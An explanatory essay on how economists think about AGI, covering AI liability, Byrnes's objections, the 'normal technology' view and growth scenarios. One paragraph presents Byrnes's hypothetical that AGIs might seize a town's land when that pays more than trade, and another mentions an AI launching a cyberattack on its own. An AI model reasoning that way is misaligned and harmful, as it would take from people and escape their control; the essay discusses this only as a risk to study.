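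If a small firm builds on another company's model and a defect in that model injures a customer, the customer can claim the full amount from the small firm, which must then try to recover the money from the model's maker. The directive stops contracts from limiting what the victim can claim, but it doesn't generally stop a large AI company from writing terms that prevent the small firm from recovering what it paid. The American bill would make such terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited the developer's liability. That would be a better way to protect small firms than exempting them, because the injured customer would still receive compensation.

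## Do economic tools built for ordinary goods fail for AI?

Lawmakers have had to decide whether an AI model is a product or a service, and economists have a similar classification problem. They divide most of what a business uses into labour (people's work) and capital (machines, buildings and other assets). A coding tool fits easily under capital, but an AI system that could run a company by itself would be harder to place.

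In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that learning economics makes people worse at thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as a combination of chips, software, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as starting companies, doing research and learning new skills. He accepted that nobody had built AGI, so his argument is about what would follow if somebody did.

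### Four objections to the way economists think

Byrnes begins with the words "labour" and "capital", arguing that AGI would be more like labour because it could retrain as an accountant or start a rival firm. Students learn to count anything that isn't a person as capital, so they come to think of AGI as something like an injection-moulding machine, which can do neither.

Economists took both sides in the discussion that followed. One economics professor agreed with Byrnes and proposed dividing production into physical work and information processing, whether people or machines do it. A critic replied that economists leave AGI out because they doubt AI will have such abilities, not because the word "capital" has confused them.

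Some economists treat AI as labour using existing economic tools. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, growth comes from adding computing power, and wages settle at the opportunity cost of the computing that would do the same job, which is the value of that computing in its best alternative use. If the chips needed for an hour of bookkeeping could earn $30 in drug research instead, an employer would pay a human bookkeeper up to $30 for that hour. If chips became so plentiful that their next-best use earned 50 cents, the bookkeeper's hourly wage would fall towards 50 cents.

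Other economists besides Restrepo are studying transformative AI. In September 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research published a book on the subject, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Byrnes's complaint applies to many economists, but no longer to the profession as a whole.

*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) argues against assuming that a market will settle at a stable price. It contrasts two well-founded economic principles. The first is that wages hold up in the long run as the population grows, because people find new things to do. The second is that the price of a manufactured product falls in the long run as demand grows, because makers expand and improve their methods. AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product, so the first principle implies that its price will hold up and the second implies that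 it will fall.

Byrnes concludes that supply and demand would chase each other upwards. If AI workers were expensive, companies would build more of them, and if they were cheap, businesses would find more for them to do. Suppose their owners reinvest everything they earn:

yearly growth in AI workers = yearly earnings of one AI worker ÷ cost of building another

If an AI worker earned $10,000 a year after running costs, and building another one cost $10,000, reinvesting the earnings would double the number of AI workers every year, making it about 1,000 times higher after ten years. If a shortage of chips or electricity raised the building cost to $50,000, the number would grow by 20% a year and rise only about sixfold in ten years.

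One reply to Byrnes is that economists use "equilibrium" more narrowly, to mean a price at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer, and such a price can exist on every day of a boom. This is correct, but it doesn't answer his claim about how fast the boom would be. A better reply is that scarce parts could slow it. Byrnes thinks firms would redesign their products around any scarce part, and he points out that human brains run on sugar, water and oxygen. He may be right in the long run, but new designs and factories take time. Until they arrive, high building costs could keep growth closer to 20% than to yearly doubling.

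Byrnes and many economists hardly disagree about GDP. He argues that AI could change the world beyond recognition while GDP growth stayed modest, because people might spend little on the cheap new technology and a lot on things that regulation keeps expensive. Suppose a country spends $10 on software and $90 on everything else. AI then lets it produce 100 times as much software at a hundredth of the price, so total spending is still $100. Output has risen nearly elevenfold when measured at the old prices, but by 11% at the new ones. The economist Phil Trammell made a similar point, that "real GDP is not a quantity", in a conversation with Epoch AI.

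A critic answered that GDP would still rise a great deal if AI transformed most industries. This objection is reasonable because the example depends on 90% of spending going to things that AI leaves unchanged. Modest GDP growth would therefore be evidence against AI transforming the whole economy, but not against AI transforming part of it.

Byrnes considers his last point the most important. Economics students learn that both sides are better off trading than having no dealings, but sometimes one side can gain even more by taking what it wants. If a group of AGIs could gain $10 million a year by trading with a town or $50 million by seizing its land, trade would be the better choice for them only if somebody could make seizure cost them more than $40 million. Byrnes therefore thinks people should ask what AGIs would want and who would have the power to stop them, and he is very pessimistic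 about the answers.

Jones and, separately, Acemoglu and Lensman built the chance of a disaster into their models, but they treated it as a number and did not ask what an AI might be trying to achieve. Economists have since begun to debate that question. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reproduces a series of questions that Daron Acemoglu posted that October. Acemoglu accepts that current models do things that conflict with human objectives, but asks whose objectives those are. He suspects that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence, and says the right regulation depends on which it is.

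### What "normal technology" means

Byrnes describes AGI as a new intelligent species. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject that view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They present this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

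Narayanan (2026) argued in a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that AI is normal in how it changes the economy. This does not mean that it is an ordinary product. In his account, developers improve the models, companies build products on them, early users learn to work with those products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. He expects the last stage to take decades and said in July 2026 that it had not really begun, even in software.

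Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if the models improve quickly. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people should not become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or more sceptical of it after a breakthrough. This is consistent, but it means test scores can't settle the argument. Evidence against their view would have to be organisations changing much faster than they did after earlier inventions.

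Capable models may still need supervision if their failures are unpredictable. Suppose an AI agent completes 70% of an office's tasks correctly. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, the office can hand those over, but if any task might fail, somebody has to check them all. Narayanan's team measured both accuracy and reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing work in which mistakes are serious, and operating without supervision.

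*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) charts views of AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles to that transformation. Many AI executives, and even some of the industry's harshest critics, take the power seriously but not the obstacles. These critics concentrate on slowing down the models. Other people take the obstacles seriously but want to preserve existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the obstacles seriously, and want to reform institutions so that people can benefit from AI sooner.

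Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but think the next step is to ask how to speed up testing, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written. The mathematical results OpenAI published in October 2026 are impressive, but they fit this pattern because a proof is unusually easy to check. They fit less well with Narayanan's suggestion in July that AI was nowhere near the great creative leaps of human scientists, since some of those leaps were proofs.

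### When a tool becomes a worker

The main disagreement is about whether AI will go on needing people to use it. If it remains a tool, the amount that a firm can use depends on its staff:

most AI work a firm can use = number of users × work that each user can direct and check

Suppose an office has ten analysts, each of whom can properly check 20 AI-written reports a week. The office has no use for a 201st report unless it hires another analyst. If AI could also do the checking, the office would order another report whenever the report was worth more than the computing it used. The number of questions worth answering and the supply of chips would then limit demand, rather than the number of users.

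Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, describes a case between the two. When he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, it had a staff of about 35, and he believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what that staff did. If all 35 used AI as a tool at $200 a month each, the council would pay $84,000 a year. If AI replaced 25 people who each cost $150,000 a year, the council would save $3.75 million a year. The most it would pay for AI would then depend on its wage bill, though competition could keep the price far below the saving.

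Furman knows the work well, but his estimate is a judgement, not a test result, and he says the reaction to his first remarks on the subject was generally negative. Epoch AI's tests also give reason for doubt, since no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Furman distinguishes between reproducing the council's past work and deciding what work to do in future. He also worries about the people who used to learn by doing the work that AI would take over.

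In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's view that AI cannot yet do any job from 2022 "end-to-end". If Chollet is right, AI was still a tool in May 2026, when Thompson wrote, although it could already reduce the number of people an employer needed.

The change from tool to worker could be sudden. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, argue that AI will transform the economy when agents can coordinate well enough, and that tests of single agents miss this. Compounding errors are one possible cause of such a threshold. If a project passes through 100 agents and each does its part correctly 99% of the time, the project succeeds 37% of the time. Raising each agent's accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single agents, raises the project's success rate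 to 90%.

Even if AI takes over much of a job, employers may not need fewer people. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that the effect depends on the economy rather than the kind of AI. Suppose AI cuts the time a lawyer spends on a lawsuit from 20 hours to five. If the lower cost raises the number of lawsuits from 100 to 200, lawyers' total hours fall from 2,000 to 1,000. If the number rises to 500, their hours increase to 2,500. Narayanan similarly points out that radiologist employment has grown even though radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically.

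This reasoning still assumes that each lawsuit needs five hours of human work. If AI could do all 20, lawyers would gain nothing from the extra lawsuits unless clients preferred a human lawyer or the law required one.

### Which methods work in both cases

Opportunity cost matters whether AI is a tool or a worker, because a chip that is busy with one task can't do another. Externalities also remain, since a hospital suffers the same loss from a cyberattack whether a criminal directed the AI or the AI acted alone. But if no human chose the attack, penalties for criminals can't deter it, so a tax or fine has to change the behaviour of the companies that build or run the AI.

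Both sides also use the idea of bottlenecks, such as the human steps that limit AI's gains in software. Restrepo assumes that growing computing power will eventually automate all the work that holds back growth. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They disagree about how long the bottlenecks will last, which theory alone can't settle.

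Forecasts based on past adoption depend much more on AI remaining a tool. As an example of how slowly people change their habits, Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. But an employer who could copy a trained AI worker would not have to wait for a thousand employees to learn the same habit. The employer might still have to reorganise the business, so the history of electricity would still be a guide to that cause of delay, though not to delays caused by slow changes in habit.

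A fixed division between capital and labour is the assumption most likely to mislead. A standard formula for a country's output, with illustrative weights, is:

output = capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

If investors double capital but the number of workers stays the same, output rises by 32%. They have to double capital again to get another 32%, so investment in machines alone brings smaller and smaller returns. If factories can make workers as well as machines, both can double, and output doubles too. Returns no longer shrink, and rapid growth can continue until something else runs short, such as land or energy.

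Economists can allow for this within the formula by counting AI workers as labour, or by letting the weights change as AI takes over more tasks. But if they keep the weights from the past and count only people as labour, they are assuming from the start that AI will remain a tool.

### What each side expects in the next few years

Byrnes and his opponents disagree more about what AGI would do once it existed than about the next year or two. In 2025 he put its arrival 5 to 25 years away, though he allowed that it could come earlier or later than that, so its absence in 2027 would not refute him. If AGI arrives, he expects growth far beyond anything in economic history.

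Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that the world would be pretty much the same in 2027. Thompson wrote in May 2026 that American GDP growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, which is consistent with their prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These two predictions are more useful tests of their view than general statements about the pace of change, because researchers can check them without waiting decades.

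Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that AI will be able to build better versions of itself by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if this happens. But Narayanan argues that it would not put everyone out of work, because "self-improvement" could mean anything from automatically testing small adjustments to replacing the world's AI researchers. METR found faster AI research at Anthropic, which falls between those extremes.

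Economists have begun to put numbers on these possibilities. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use one model for both small and very large changes by 2030:

| | Modest change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | AI adds less than 0.5 points a year | Reaches 15% a year |
| Unemployment | AI adds 0.1 points overall | Nearly one in five cognitive workers |
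| Labour's share of income | Not given in the summary | Falls from 60% to 45% |

In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. If growth stayed at 15%, the economy would double about every five years. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and their publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to a company with an interest in the outcome. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults. Their views varied widely, but the median answers matched the middle of the three scenarios, in which GDP rises by 8% and cognitive employment falls by 4% by 2030.
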